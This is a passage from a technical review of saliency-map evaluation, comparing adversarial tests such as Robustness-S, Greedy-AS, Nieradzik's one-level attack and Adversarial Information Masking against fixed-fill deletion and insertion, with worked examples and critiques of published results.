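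They object to removal because, as the black cat illustrated, a fill can't test a feature that already has the fill's value. In a handwritten 7, drawn in white on black, the black pixels at the upper left matter because turning them white would make the digit look like a 9. Painting them black changes nothing, but an adversary can brighten them.

### Two assumptions and a distance

The test rests on two assumptions:

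1. If the important features stay fixed, changes to the other features have a weaker influence on the prediction.
2. If only the important features may change, even a small change can easily alter the prediction.

For a set of features S, the distance is

Robustness-S = the smallest ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δᵢ = 0 for every feature i outside S.

Here f(x) is the predicted class, δ is the change to the input, and ‖δ‖ is the size of that change. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues measure this size by Euclidean length in their experiments.

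Each map gets two scores. The evaluator takes the top-ranked features as the highlighted set and computes the distance when only those features may change, which should be small, and the distance when only the rest may change, which should be large. Repeating this for highlighted sets of different sizes gives two curves, and the area under each is a score.

A linear model shows which maps this favours. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, and the class changes when the output falls by m. Then

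Robustness-S = m / √(sum of wᵢ² over the features in S).

With weights of 1 and 2 and m = 0.1, the change needed is 0.1 if only the first feature changes, 0.05 if only the second does, and 0.045 if both do. Ranking features by the size of their weights, as a plain gradient map does, is best on both scores. The input values do not appear in the formula. In a linear model, the adversarial test therefore also favours a particular map, the plain gradient, whereas deletion with a black fill favoured gradient times input.

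In non-linear models, a map can do well on one score and poorly on the other. For example, suppose a model predicts "fire" if either of two detectors reads above 0.5, both read 0.9, and a map highlights only the first. Changing the first detector alone cannot alter the prediction, so the map gets the worst possible result on the first score. Changing the second detector alone cannot alter it either, so the map gets the best possible result on the second score. If the model instead needs both detectors above 0.5, lowering either reading by just over 0.4 changes the prediction, so the map does well on the first score and poorly on the second. Redundant evidence therefore hurts the first score and helps the second, which is a good reason to report both.

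*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) gives some formal support for linking importance to adversarial changes. It proves, for discrete features, that a feature belongs to some minimal adversarial example if and only if it is relevant, meaning that it appears in at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. But a minimal adversarial example here is one that changes a minimal set of features, and each of them may change by any amount. The proof therefore doesn't show that the most important features need the smallest change, which is what the test assumes.

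### Confining the attack to a subset

Finding the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks, so Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues search for it with PGD. At each step, they reset every feature outside S to its original value. Suppose a gradient step has produced the change (0.3, −0.4, 0.5) and S contains only the first two features. Resetting the third leaves (0.3, −0.4, 0), which has length 0.5. If the current limit on length is 0.25, the projection halves the change to (0.15, −0.2, 0).

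The attack runs for up to 100 steps at a given limit. A binary search then lowers the limit if the attack succeeded and raises it if it failed.

PGD can miss the smallest change, so it may overestimate the distance but never underestimates it. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) stress this weakness in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*. An overestimate makes a map look better than it is when the attack changes the unhighlighted features, and worse when it changes the highlighted ones. Verification methods give a lower bound on the distance, but Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues found them too slow, and their bounds often too loose, to use here.

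### Greedy-AS

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues also built a saliency method, Greedy-AS, that optimises their own scores. A simple greedy method would start with an empty set and keep adding whichever feature improves the score most. This fails in the fire example, where changing either detector alone has no effect, so both look useless.

Greedy-AS tries features in groups. In each round, it draws 5,000 random subsets of the features not yet chosen, adds each subset to those already chosen, and computes the robustness of the combined set. A linear regression then estimates how much each feature contributes on average. The method adds the best 5% of the features and starts the next round. The regression coefficients of the first round are known in game theory as Banzhaf values, which are related to the Shapley value.

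Greedy-AS benefits from both its greedy selection and its regression. On MNIST, when only the unhighlighted pixels could change, it scored 98.0, compared with 83.6 for the simple greedy method and 86.4 for a single round of regression.

### What the scores showed

The main experiments used 100 random examples from each of three datasets. The models were a convolutional network with 99% accuracy on MNIST, a standard ResNet on ImageNet, and a recurrent network with 71% accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted into ten topics. For images, the highlighted share ranged from 5% to 45% of the pixels. For text, the attack could change the vectors that represent the top five words.

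The table gives the areas under the curves. "Rest" means only the unhighlighted features could change, so higher is better. "Top" means only the highlighted features could change, so lower is better. The smooth-mask method, which applies only to images, searches for a compact region whose removal lowers the class score.

| | MNIST, rest | MNIST, top | ImageNet, rest | ImageNet, top | Yahoo!, rest | Yahoo!, top |
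|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.4 | 193.8 | 18.0 | 56.1 | 1.71 | 7.64 |
| Plain gradient | 88.0 | 91.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 | 1.97 | 2.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 86.0 | 92.0 | 26.0 | 46.3 | 1.86 | 3.14 |
| SHAP | 75.5 | 101.5 | 18.3 | 60.0 | 1.81 | 3.34 |
| Smooth mask | 78.6 | 176.6 | 21.6 | 158.0 | – | – |
| Greedy-AS | 98.0 | 82.8 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 2.13 | 2.41 |

Plain gradients do surprisingly well for a method that researchers usually treat as a baseline. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues suspect this is because gradients don't depend on a reference value. Judging by the linear formula, a more direct reason may be that the gradient describes which small changes move the output, and the test measures the smallest change that alters the prediction.

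On ImageNet, attacking the pixels highlighted by the smooth mask was much harder than attacking random pixels. ROAR gave clumped masks a large advantage over scattered ones. The adversarial test may instead favor scattered masks, since scattered pixels can cover sensitive points all over the image, but the result from one method is only weak evidence for this.

Greedy-AS comes first in every column, but this is close to circular because Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues designed it for these scores. They concede that the result might not be surprising. Even so, the method's lead over plain gradients in the "ImageNet, top" column was not statistically significant.

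They ran two other tests to support Greedy-AS. In the first, they replaced the last layer of the network with random weights, and the Greedy-AS map changed a lot, as it should if it depends on the model. The rank correlation between the maps before and after was 0.18, compared with 0.30 for plain gradients and 0.11 for SHAP. In the second, they asked 30 people with a computer science background to mark keywords in 30 sentences. Greedy-AS matched their choices best, with an average precision of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for expected gradients (a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines) and 0.25 for a random ranking. I would give the randomisation test more weight than the keyword test, because a network that misclassifies 29% of questions may well rely on words that people would not pick.

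### Changing the reference value

The paper's most useful experiment varies the value that replaces hidden pixels in ordinary insertion and deletion tests. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues kept the maps fixed and filled hidden pixels with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or random values. SHAP and integrated gradients had both used zero, which is black on MNIST, as their baseline. These are the areas under the curve on MNIST for three of the fills. Higher is better for insertion and lower for deletion.

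| | Insertion, black | Insertion, grey | Insertion, white | Deletion, black | Deletion, grey | Deletion, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 121 | 49 | 81 | 453 | 393 | 496 |
| Plain gradient | 393 | 218 | 235 | 215 | 210 | 364 |
| Integrated gradients | 803 | 318 | 207 | 135 | 259 | 372 |
| SHAP | 657 | 137 | 90 | 66 | 271 | 648 |
| Greedy-AS | 502 | 480 | 314 | 252 | 156 | 224 |

SHAP has the best deletion score with a black fill but scores worse than random with a white one. The effect is milder on Yahoo! Answers. When zero vectors replace the hidden words, SHAP has the best insertion score, 8.63 compared with 3.64 for Greedy-AS. When random word vectors replace them, SHAP's score falls to 0.07 and Greedy-AS has the best score, 0.21.

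Greedy-AS changes less, and Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues describe it as stable and among the top methods across fills. Their description is mostly fair, but with a black fill on MNIST, Greedy-AS ranks only sixth of nine methods on deletion.

Their explanation of one ImageNet result is harder to accept. SHAP beat Greedy-AS on deletion with random fills, 143 to 220, and they suspect that SHAP's noisy maps had picked out pixels that are easy to disrupt but have no meaning. The same objection could apply to Greedy-AS, which is designed to select easily disrupted pixels. They defend it by saying that its regions look meaningful in the pictures, but these tests were supposed to replace that kind of visual judgement.

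### Whether the worst case bounds ordinary removal

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues argue that optimising their scores "could roughly be seen as" optimising a lower bound on insertion and deletion. They reason that an adversarial change is the worst possible change, so if it doesn't alter the prediction, filling the same features with black or a blur shouldn't either.

If the smallest change to the unhighlighted pixels that alters the predicted class has length r, then every replacement that changes those pixels by less than r leaves the class unchanged. A replacement that changes them by more than r may or may not alter the class, and the test does not show which.

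Ordinary fills change an image by far more than the limit. The MNIST curves cover highlighted shares from 5% to 45%, so if the horizontal axis is in percent, as the size of the areas suggests, dividing an area by 40 gives the average distance. For Greedy-AS this is about 2.45 when only the pixels outside the highlighted set may change. Turning six pixels from black to white is a change of that length, since √6 ≈ 2.45. An insertion test that shows 45% of the pixels and fills the rest with random values alters about 431 pixels. If these were originally black or white, the change has a length of about 12, roughly five times the limit. On ImageNet the average distance is 0.79, which is less than the change from taking one colour channel of a single pixel from full brightness to zero.

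For deletion, the argument fails even within the limit, because the worst case only gives a lower bound on the class score. A good deletion result needs a low score, and a low lower bound doesn't guarantee one. In a linear model, for example, the pixel with the largest negative weight may already be black. The adversary can then lower the score a lot by brightening it, while filling it with black changes nothing. The argument is sounder for insertion, where a good result needs a high score, because a high lower bound does keep the score up.

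So the bound doesn't explain the good insertion and deletion results for Greedy-AS, which are an empirical finding. With random fills, it had the best insertion score on all three datasets and the best deletion score on two. With black fills on MNIST it came sixth, as one might expect if no general guarantee exists.

### Undoing a change of one brightness level

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, make the difference in scale explicit. They describe deletion to black as an attack that may move a pixel by up to 255 of its 255 brightness levels. Their own test moves each pixel by one level:

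1. Run the fast gradient sign method on the whole image with a step of one brightness level.
2. Skip the image if the attack fails to change the prediction.
3. Restore the original pixel values, starting with the pixels that the saliency map ranks highest.
4. Plot the probability of the class during the restoration. A large area under the curve is good.

Robustness-S measures how large a change is needed to alter the prediction, whereas this test measures how a change of fixed size affects the prediction. This test also needs much less computation, because it uses the same attack for every map and every step. However, it does not recompute the attack for the pixels still altered, so a partly restored image is not the worst case for those pixels.

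Nieradzik and colleagues tested 16 maps with five convolutional networks on each of three datasets (ImageNet, pet photographs, and chest X-rays). Two of the maps were controls that ignore the model. One was random, and the other was made with the Canny edge detector, a standard algorithm for finding outlines. The researchers reasoned that a sound test should rank the random map last and the edge map second to last.

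| | Edge map second to last | Random map last | Agreement between rankings | Steps in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, black | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0.24 | 65% |
| Insertion, black | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 0.35 | 67% |
| Insertion, blur | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.43 | 65% |
| One-level attack | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.47 | 97% |

The agreement column gives Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, averaged over pairs of the 15 rankings. The last column gives the share of steps at which the probability moved in the direction the test predicts or did not change.

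Passing the control check 15 times out of 15 is good evidence that the test separates maps that depend on the model from maps that do not. Deletion did badly on this check, on average scoring the random map slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.302 against 0.310, where lower is better). The lead in agreement is small, though, since 0.47 and 0.43 have standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.31.

SmoothGrad had the highest average score, 0.562, followed by plain gradients at 0.544 and the next best map at 0.496. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best map currently available. But the test's design strongly favors gradients. A change of one level is so small that the network behaves almost linearly, so restoring pixel i returns an amount proportional to |∂f/∂xᵢ|. The best possible order therefore ranks pixels by gradient size. SmoothGrad is closely related to the plain gradient because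 it averages nearby gradients.

The same reasoning explains the smooth curves. In a linear region every restored pixel raises the class score, so a figure near 100% is expected whether or not the map is good. Larger attacks of four or eight levels gave less regular curves, as expected once the network stops behaving linearly. Nieradzik and colleagues interpret irregular curves as a sign of distribution shift. Nieradzik (2025), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Microscopic Wood Identification*, gives an explanation for some of them that does not involve distribution shift. A visible tail may suggest a dog until more pixels show that it belongs to a cat.

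Switching to PGD raised the attack's success rate on the chest X-rays from 95.8% to 100% but didn't change the ranking of the maps, so the ranking doesn't depend on the strength of the attack. Because PGD also uses gradients, this comparison can't show whether the test favors gradient-based maps.

Nieradzik's dissertation generalizes the idea to a masking operator with three requirements. On average, masking more pixels should never raise the model's confidence. Masking nothing should leave the confidence unchanged, and masking everything should bring it to zero. Masking a good map's highest-ranked pixels should lower confidence more than masking random ones.

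To compare operators, Nieradzik grew a square from the centre of each of 1,500 ImageNet images, where the main object usually is, and recorded a ResNet-18's confidence. With the one-level attack, confidence dropped to about a fifth of its original value by the time the square covered 20% of the image. Filling the square with black, blur or noise lowered confidence more gradually, and the results varied more from image to image. The attack is designed to lower confidence, so a fast drop is expected even though, as in the earlier rounding example, nearly all the class information is still there. Nieradzik instead takes the steep, steady fall as a sign that the attack removes information more reliably.

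### Whether adversarial inputs are natural enough

Nieradzik and colleagues address the objection that adversarial images are also unnatural, so the test swaps one kind of strange input for another. They argue that a change of one level is no larger than a slight shift in brightness, which training often includes, and show that the histogram of pixel values hardly changes.

An attack works because of how its changes are arranged, which a histogram ignores. Nieradzik and colleagues themselves note that many patterns of ±1 leave the output alone. In a linear approximation, the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel in a random pattern but all add up in an attack. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if all the gradients were equally large, the attack would move the score about √150,528 ≈ 388 times as far as a typical random pattern of the same size. Camera noise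 or a change in lighting would almost never produce such a pattern. Being close to a natural image therefore does not make the attacked image typical of natural images.

Another reply is that ordinary removal has the same problem. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a detector for out-of-distribution inputs on CIFAR-10. It flagged 10% of the original test images, 64% of the images with the top-ranked tenth of their features removed, and nearly 100% of the images that showed only that tenth on black. They also found that removing random features often did more damage than removing top-ranked ones. For example, a program that detects security flaws in code lost 88% of its score when they deleted a random fifth of the words, but only 72% when they deleted the fifth that a gradient map ranked highest. They suspect that masked inputs have "adversarial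 effects". If so, an evaluator who picks a grey fill still creates adversarial inputs, but without controlling them. This is a fair objection to fixed fills, but it does not make a deliberate attack natural, and they did not test the detector on one-level attacks.

One reply is that an adversarial change may be meaningful. *Discussion and Author Responses*, a published exchange about adversarial examples, describes "useful non-robust features", which are patterns that a small change can disrupt but that help predict the class in new data. A network that relies on such a pattern is using real evidence, even if people can't see it, and a faithful map should highlight the pixels involved. The exchange adds that a model doesn't necessarily learn these patterns just because they are in the data. So when an attack on a few pixels succeeds, the evaluator still can't tell whether it disrupted evidence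 that helps predict the class in new images or a quirk of that network.

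## Replacing features with adversarial values: a direct comparison with fixed masks

Adversarial Information Masking (AIM) is a masking test that replaces features with values generated by an adversarial attack on the model. Hsieh and colleagues compared AIM with zeroing and interpolation on the same networks and saliency maps, so their results show how much a map's score depends on the masking operator and whether an adversarial operator works better.

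### One attack for every map

For each input x, the evaluator runs PGD once on all the features together and copies values from the result, x_adv, into the features that the mask M selects:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ x_adv.

Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, and the attack changes them to 0.23, 0.47 and 0.87. If a map ranks the third pixel highest, the first altered image in MoRF order is (0.20, 0.50, 0.87). The evaluation uses the same adversarial copy for every saliency map and both orders.

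The attack takes ten steps. Hsieh and colleagues set its size limit so that replacing every feature reduces the model's performance to about chance, which would be 10% for ten equally common classes. This is sensible because otherwise the curves for a fragile network and a robust one would end at very different heights, and their areas would be hard to compare.

They also say that a perturbation of this size is strong enough "to eliminate predictive information". Chance accuracy doesn't show that even the model's own outputs have lost this information. Suppose there are three equally common classes, and the attacked model calls every cat a dog and every dog or fox a fox. Its accuracy is one third, which is chance, but the output "dog" always means the input is a cat, so the outputs still carry 0.92 of the label's 1.58 bits.

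AIM summarises the curves in three scores, all of which should be high for a good map:

- AOC is the area over the MoRF curve. It rewards a map whose top-ranked features do a lot of damage when replaced.
- AUC is the area under the LeRF curve. It rewards a map whose bottom-ranked features do little damage.
- ABC is the area between the two curves.

In the earlier goldfish example, the areas under the two curves were 0.30 and 0.72, so AOC is 0.70, AUC is 0.72 and ABC is 0.42. If all three scores come from the same pair of curves, ABC equals AOC + AUC − 1.

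### Images, sounds and brain recordings

Hsieh and colleagues used 48 configurations across nine datasets. The three image datasets were pet photographs, ImageNet and brain scans, each with three convolutional networks, for 9 configurations. The three audio datasets were spoken digits and two collections of everyday noises. Each had four networks, two that took the raw waveform and two that took a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time, for 12 configurations. The last three datasets were EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp. Each had three networks, and the features to replace were electrodes, time windows or frequencies, for 27 configurations.

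ROAD's interpolation works on a grid of pixels, so Hsieh and colleagues extended it to the other kinds of feature in a version called mdROAD. For spectrograms and electrodes, mdROAD uses the same neighbour weights as ROAD. For frequencies, it removes a whole band, fits a smooth curve to the rest of the power spectrum, and fills in the missing strengths from that curve. It doesn't change the phases, so some information about timing remains. A peak at the frequency of a flickering light would disappear, which is what the evaluator wants if that peak distinguishes the classes.

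For time windows, mdROAD generates random noise tied to the original signal at the beginning, middle and end of the window. The Hurst index controls how jagged the noise is, and Hsieh and colleagues set it to 0.00001, almost the most jagged value possible. At that setting, the correlation between two moments hardly depends on how far apart they are, so the result is close to white noise around a constant level. This should destroy class information well, but it is probably out of distribution, because Hsieh and colleagues describe brain signals as having long-range structure. A poor result for mdROAD on time windows may therefore be due to this particular noise and not to interpolation in general.

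The comparison also leaves out values filled in by generative models. Zhu et al. (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, reconstruct the masked regions with a diffusion model, which could be a stronger competitor than zeros or neighbouring values.

### Agreement between the two orders

Hsieh and colleagues compared the operators by the correlation between their MoRF and LeRF rankings, as Rong and colleagues did for ROAD. In their summary, AIM has the highest correlation in 30 of the 48 configurations. Their detailed results give 31, because AIM wins nine audio configurations there instead of eight. The averages below come from the detailed results.

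| | Configurations | AIM highest | AIM | mdROAD | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 9 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.54 | −0.22 |
| Audio | 12 | 9 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| EEG electrodes | 9 | 7 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| EEG time windows | 9 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| EEG frequencies | 9 | 6 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

AIM has the best average in every row, but its lead is small for images and for time windows. On ImageNet, interpolation scored highest with all three networks, at 0.76, 0.82 and 0.76, compared with AIM's 0.49, 0.55 and 0.61. For images, AIM scored highest only on the brain scans and with two of the three networks for pets. On one EEG configuration with time windows, AIM's correlation was −0.04, while zeroing reached 0.50.

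Zeroing does so badly on images because of the shape of the masks. Integrated gradients has the highest AOC under zeroing, 0.843, but an AUC of only 0.542. Grad-CAM has an AOC of 0.762 and an AUC of 0.788. Scattered black pixels seem to disrupt a network more than a solid black patch does, whether they are ranked most or least relevant. A scattered map therefore scores well in MoRF order and poorly in LeRF order, so ranking the methods by AOC nearly reverses their ranking by AUC.

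A high correlation can also arise because the effects of the replacements add up. Suppose replacing each feature lowers the output by a fixed amount, regardless of which other features have been replaced. Since the top k features and the remaining n − k make up the whole input, the drop from replacing the top k equals the total drop minus the drop from replacing the rest. AOC and AUC then differ by the same constant for every map, so the two orders rank the maps identically. This holds for any replacement values, including useless ones. A network's response to small changes is closer to this additive case than its response to black pixels is. AIM would therefore tend to produce consistent rankings even if they were wrong.

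### What a random map can reveal about an operator

Hsieh and colleagues also ran the random-map check described earlier and treat any nonzero ABC in it as a bias introduced by the operator. On images, the random map's ABC was 0.000 for AIM, 0.022 for mdROAD and −0.001 for zeroing. On EEG time windows, it was 0.003, 0.006 and 0.126, respectively.

On images, zeroing passes about as well as AIM, although its two orders disagree badly there. A random order should produce no gap under any operator. The random map's AOC, which was 0.527 for AIM and 0.763 for zeroing, is more revealing. Grad-CAM scored 0.762 under zeroing, so by this measure one of the leading image methods was no better than the random map.

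The published image scores fit the formula ABC = AOC + AUC − 1 almost exactly, but the EEG score for zeroing does not. For EEG time windows, the random map had an AOC of 0.521 and an AUC of 0.460, which would give an ABC of −0.019, not the reported 0.126. The EEG scores seem to come from a different calculation, so it would be unwise to compare them with the image scores or to treat 0.126 as a measured gap between two curves.

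*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used a random feature order in the older way, as a benchmark for real saliency methods, to show how much of the drop in the model's output came from unfamiliar inputs.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. When they replaced patches with black, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.355 for a random map and between 0.346 and 0.358 for six saliency methods. The black value lay outside the range of the real scans, and it lowered the model's confidence so fast that the order of replacement hardly mattered.

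They then left the selected patches out of the transformer's attention calculation, so they needed no replacement value. The random map now scored 0.512, while the two best methods, Grad-CAM and a method that combines gradients with attention, both scored 0.336. This separates the random map from the best methods much better, but it doesn't prove that the real methods are ranked correctly. AIM's experiments could not include leaving patches out of attention, because Hsieh and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, which limits its medical use more than it limits the test, since a map can be faithful to a poor classifier.

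*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares each explanation of a language model's prediction with 50 random sets of the same number of words. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats at preserving the prediction when the other words are either deleted or replaced with words from other examples in the dataset. For one Llama model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the words with the highest attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. In five of 28 such combinations of model and task, the choice between deletion and replacement determined whether the win rate passed the paper's 55% threshold for positive evidence.

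With deletion, 18 of 56 explanations did worse than random. Basu and Chakraborty call these "anti-faithful", which is a strong word for the 16 that had win rates between 40% and 50%. The other two clearly failed, but an evaluator could not have noticed even those without the random sets.

### The winning method changes with the operator

Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of saliency methods depends heavily on the fixed replacement, and AIM adds another ranking. The table gives the method with the highest ABC under each operator. "Unsigned" means that Hsieh and colleagues took absolute values, so a strongly negative score counts as important.

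| | AIM | mdROAD | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Smooth Grad-CAM++ (0.538) | Grad-CAM (0.596) | Grad-CAM (0.555) |
| Audio waveforms | Unsigned gradient (0.261) | Unsigned integrated gradients (0.307) | Unsigned integrated gradients (0.302) |
| Audio spectrograms | Unsigned SmoothGrad (0.431) | Gradient (0.657) | SmoothGrad (0.268) |
| EEG electrodes | Unsigned gradient, level with two others (0.137) | Integrated gradients (0.166) | Integrated gradients (0.500) |
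| EEG time windows | SmoothGrad-Squared (0.098) | SmoothGrad-Squared, level with one other (0.103) | Integrated gradients (0.501) |
| EEG frequencies | Gradient (0.258) | SmoothGrad (0.234) | SmoothGrad (0.735) |

Some of these wins mean little because the differences are small. With AIM on images, the four class activation methods scored between 0.522 and 0.538, while the standard deviation of each across datasets and networks was about 0.10. One method might still beat the others slightly on every network, which such standard deviations would hide, but the published averages don't show that. Hsieh and colleagues also point out that in one brain scan, the method that scored best with AIM highlights an area closer to the pituitary gland than Grad-CAM does. That is reassuring to a doctor, but it isn't evidence of what the network used.

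Other differences are too large to dismiss. On spectrograms, the plain gradient is the best method under mdROAD, with an ABC of 0.657, but under AIM it scores 0.003, about the same as the random map.

A linear model made up for this report shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + x₂, the input is (0.1, 2), and the attack can move each feature by at most 0.5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 2. The attack lowers both features by 0.5, so replacing only x₁ with its adversarial value lowers the score by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and replacing only x₂ lowers it by 0.5.

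| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | 2 |
| Cost of zeroing | 0.3 | 2 |
| Cost of the adversarial value | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Zeroing favours gradient times input, while AIM, like Robustness-S, favours the size of the gradient. Neither map is wrong, since they measure different things.

The EEG results fit this pattern well. When features are replaced with zeros, integrated gradients, with its usual all-zero baseline, ranks first for both electrodes and time windows. Under AIM, an unsigned gradient method or SmoothGrad-Squared ranks first in both cases.

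*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured the same effect in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model has 604 classes of connection between cell types, few enough to disable each in turn and record what happened. Dhawan compared these results with a quick gradient estimate of each connection's effect. When the estimate assumed that the connection's signal became zero, but the experiment replaced it with an average from other films, the rank correlation was only 0.126. When the estimate assumed the same average, the correlation rose to 0.872. A cruder measure, how well the estimate separates important connections from unimportant ones, rose only from 0.933 to 0.970. So an estimate that assumes the wrong replacement may still find roughly the right components but rank them poorly. Dhawan tested connections inside a network, but the same arithmetic applies to input features.

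Using adversarial values doesn't settle how saliency methods rank either. Nieradzik and colleagues ran their one-level attack on ImageNet and pet photographs with five networks, including the three used for AIM. SmoothGrad ranked first, the plain gradient second, and Smooth Grad-CAM++ eleventh of the 14 real maps. With AIM, Smooth Grad-CAM++ ranked first with an ABC of 0.538, while SmoothGrad scored 0.404 and the plain gradient 0.362.

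The order of replacement can't explain this reversal. Nieradzik and colleagues restore the top-ranked pixels first, which produces the same images as LeRF order in reverse, and AIM's AUC, which uses LeRF order, also puts the class activation maps ahead. The cause may be the strength of the attack, the way each group turned gradients into one score per pixel, or differences in the datasets and networks. Until someone isolates the cause, an evaluator who reports that a method "wins under adversarial masking" should specify the kind of adversarial masking used.

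### Signed and unsigned scores

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that for waveforms, spectrograms and EEG signals over time, the size of a saliency score often reflects the model's sensitivity better than its sign does. They base this on the poor results of signed methods under LeRF, where replacing the features with the most negative scores causes a sharp early drop.

For AIM, that drop follows from how the attack works. Suppose the linear example has a third feature, with weight −3. The attack raises this feature to lower the score, so the three adversarial values lower the score by 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A signed gradient map ranks the features 3, 1, −3. Replacing them in that order lowers the score by a total of 1.5, 2 and 3.5 after each step. The opposite order gives the same totals, so the MoRF and LeRF curves coincide and the ABC is zero. An unsigned map ranks both features with weights of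 magnitude 3 first. Its totals are 1.5, 3 and 3.5 in MoRF order and 0.5, 2 and 3.5 in LeRF order, so the curves separate.

This would explain why the signed gradient scored the same as a random map on spectrograms. The sign can still be useful to a person who asks which sounds made the network predict "dog". They want to know what supported that prediction and what counted against it, and an unsigned map doesn't distinguish the two. AIM instead measures where changing the input most easily changes the model's prediction.

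With a fixed replacement, removing evidence against the predicted class raises the score. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) show in *TIMING* that these increases can cancel the decreases from removing supporting evidence, which makes a good ranking look poor. If four moments in a recording contribute +3, −3, +1 and +1 to the score, removing the two largest in magnitude leaves the score unchanged, while removing the two smallest lowers it by 2. A map that ranks the small contributions first therefore does better on the test.

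Jang and colleagues saw this when predicting whether hospital patients would die. After they masked the 10% of data points that signed integrated gradients ranked highest, the classifier kept 85.5% of its predictions. With the unsigned version it kept 97.4%, so by the usual reading the unsigned map is much worse. They therefore remove the points one at a time and add up the size of every change in the prediction, whether up or down. In the small example, the large contributions now score 3 + 3 = 6 and the small ones 2. On the hospital data, this score reversed the order of the two versions, with 0.342 for unsigned integrated gradients and 0.248 for signed.

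Adding up every change fixes the cancellation, but any jumps in the model's output caused by unfamiliar masked inputs also add to the score. Jang and colleagues mention the related problem that a method could raise its score by alternating positive and negative points, and they advise against using signs to arrange the order that way.

Taking absolute values causes a different problem when the features are frequencies. If a saliency map over time rises and falls ten times a second, its absolute value peaks twenty times a second, so a frequency analysis of the unsigned map would point to 20 Hz when the model relies on 10 Hz. Hsieh and colleagues tested this explanation on EEG responses to flickering lights by replacing the component at half of each selected frequency, and the scores of the unsigned methods improved. They present this as a way to diagnose the problem, not to fix it, because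 real EEG signals contain harmonics of their own. The doubling could explain why the signed gradient has the best AIM score for frequencies, 0.258 against 0.145 for its unsigned version, although unsigned methods do better for electrodes and time windows.

### AIM is not the worst case for a subset

PGD optimizes x_adv to harm the model's prediction as much as possible when the model receives all of x_adv. AIM then gives the model only part of x_adv, which may not be harmful by itself.

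Here is another made-up example, again not from the paper. Let the score be

f = x₁ − 3x₁x₂ − 2x₂

at the input (0, 0), where f = 0, and let each feature move by at most 1. The lowest score within these limits is −4, at (1, 1). PGD finds it in nine steps of 0.2. At first the attack lowers x₁, because x₁ raises the score while x₂ is small. Once x₂ passes ⅓, the product term dominates and the attack turns round and raises x₁.

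| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, (0, 0) | 0 |
| Full attack, (1, 1) | −4 |
| Only x₁ copied from the full attack, (1, 0) | 1 |
| Attack on x₁ alone, (−1, 0) | −1 |

Copying only x₁ from the full attack raises the score by 1, although attacking x₁ alone would lower it by 1. The full attack raises x₁ only because it also raises x₂. If a map ranks x₁ first, its AIM curve therefore starts by rising when it should fall.

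Robustness-S avoids this by running a new attack for each subset of features, which takes much more computation. AIM's drop can never exceed the worst possible drop for the same subset and limits, so it gives a lower bound on how vulnerable those features are. The bound may be loose for some maps and tight for others. An attack on an image builds up patterns across neighbouring pixels, which a compact mask copies whole and a scattered mask only in fragments. This could be one reason the class activation maps, which are smooth and compact, do so well under AIM. Hsieh and colleagues didn't test this, but an evaluator could do so by comparing random single pixels with random rectangles, as Song and colleagues did for ROAR.

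### Misleading a model and removing information

Despite the name "information masking", the adversarial values that AIM writes into the selected features usually leave the predictive information in place, as in the earlier rounding example. Zeroing removes that information because it writes the same value into every image. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) shows a photograph of a cab that a network classifies as an ambulance after an attack. The change is hard to see, so a person would still call the altered picture a cab.

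An attack can even add information about the class. PGD uses the true label to calculate which direction increases the loss, so the pixel values it produces depend on the label. Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common, and a border pixel has the value 0.50 in every image and so carries no information about the class. If a linear classifier gives this pixel a small weight in favour of A, an attack with a limit of 0.03 lowers the pixel to 0.47 in images of A and raises it to 0.53 in images of B. The pixel now identifies the class in every image, so its predictive information has risen from 0 bits to 1 bit, even though the attack has made the classifier less accurate.

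A zero or grey fill can't leak the label if the mask is the same for every image, because the fill doesn't depend on the label. The leak doesn't distort AIM's own scores, since the original network is never trained on the altered pixels, but it rules out combining AIM with retraining. The AIM curve shows how much the network's performance drops when adversarial values replace the pixels a map selected, but because of the leak, that drop can't be interpreted as a number of bits lost.

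As with Robustness-S, those places may hold evidence that the network normally uses, such as a cab's roof sign, or they may only be places where the network is easy to fool. If an attack can easily fool the network through a patch of sky that has never affected its prediction for an ordinary photograph, a map would score better under AIM for highlighting the sky, but probably not under zeroing or a realistic fill. We can't distinguish these two cases from the AIM curves.

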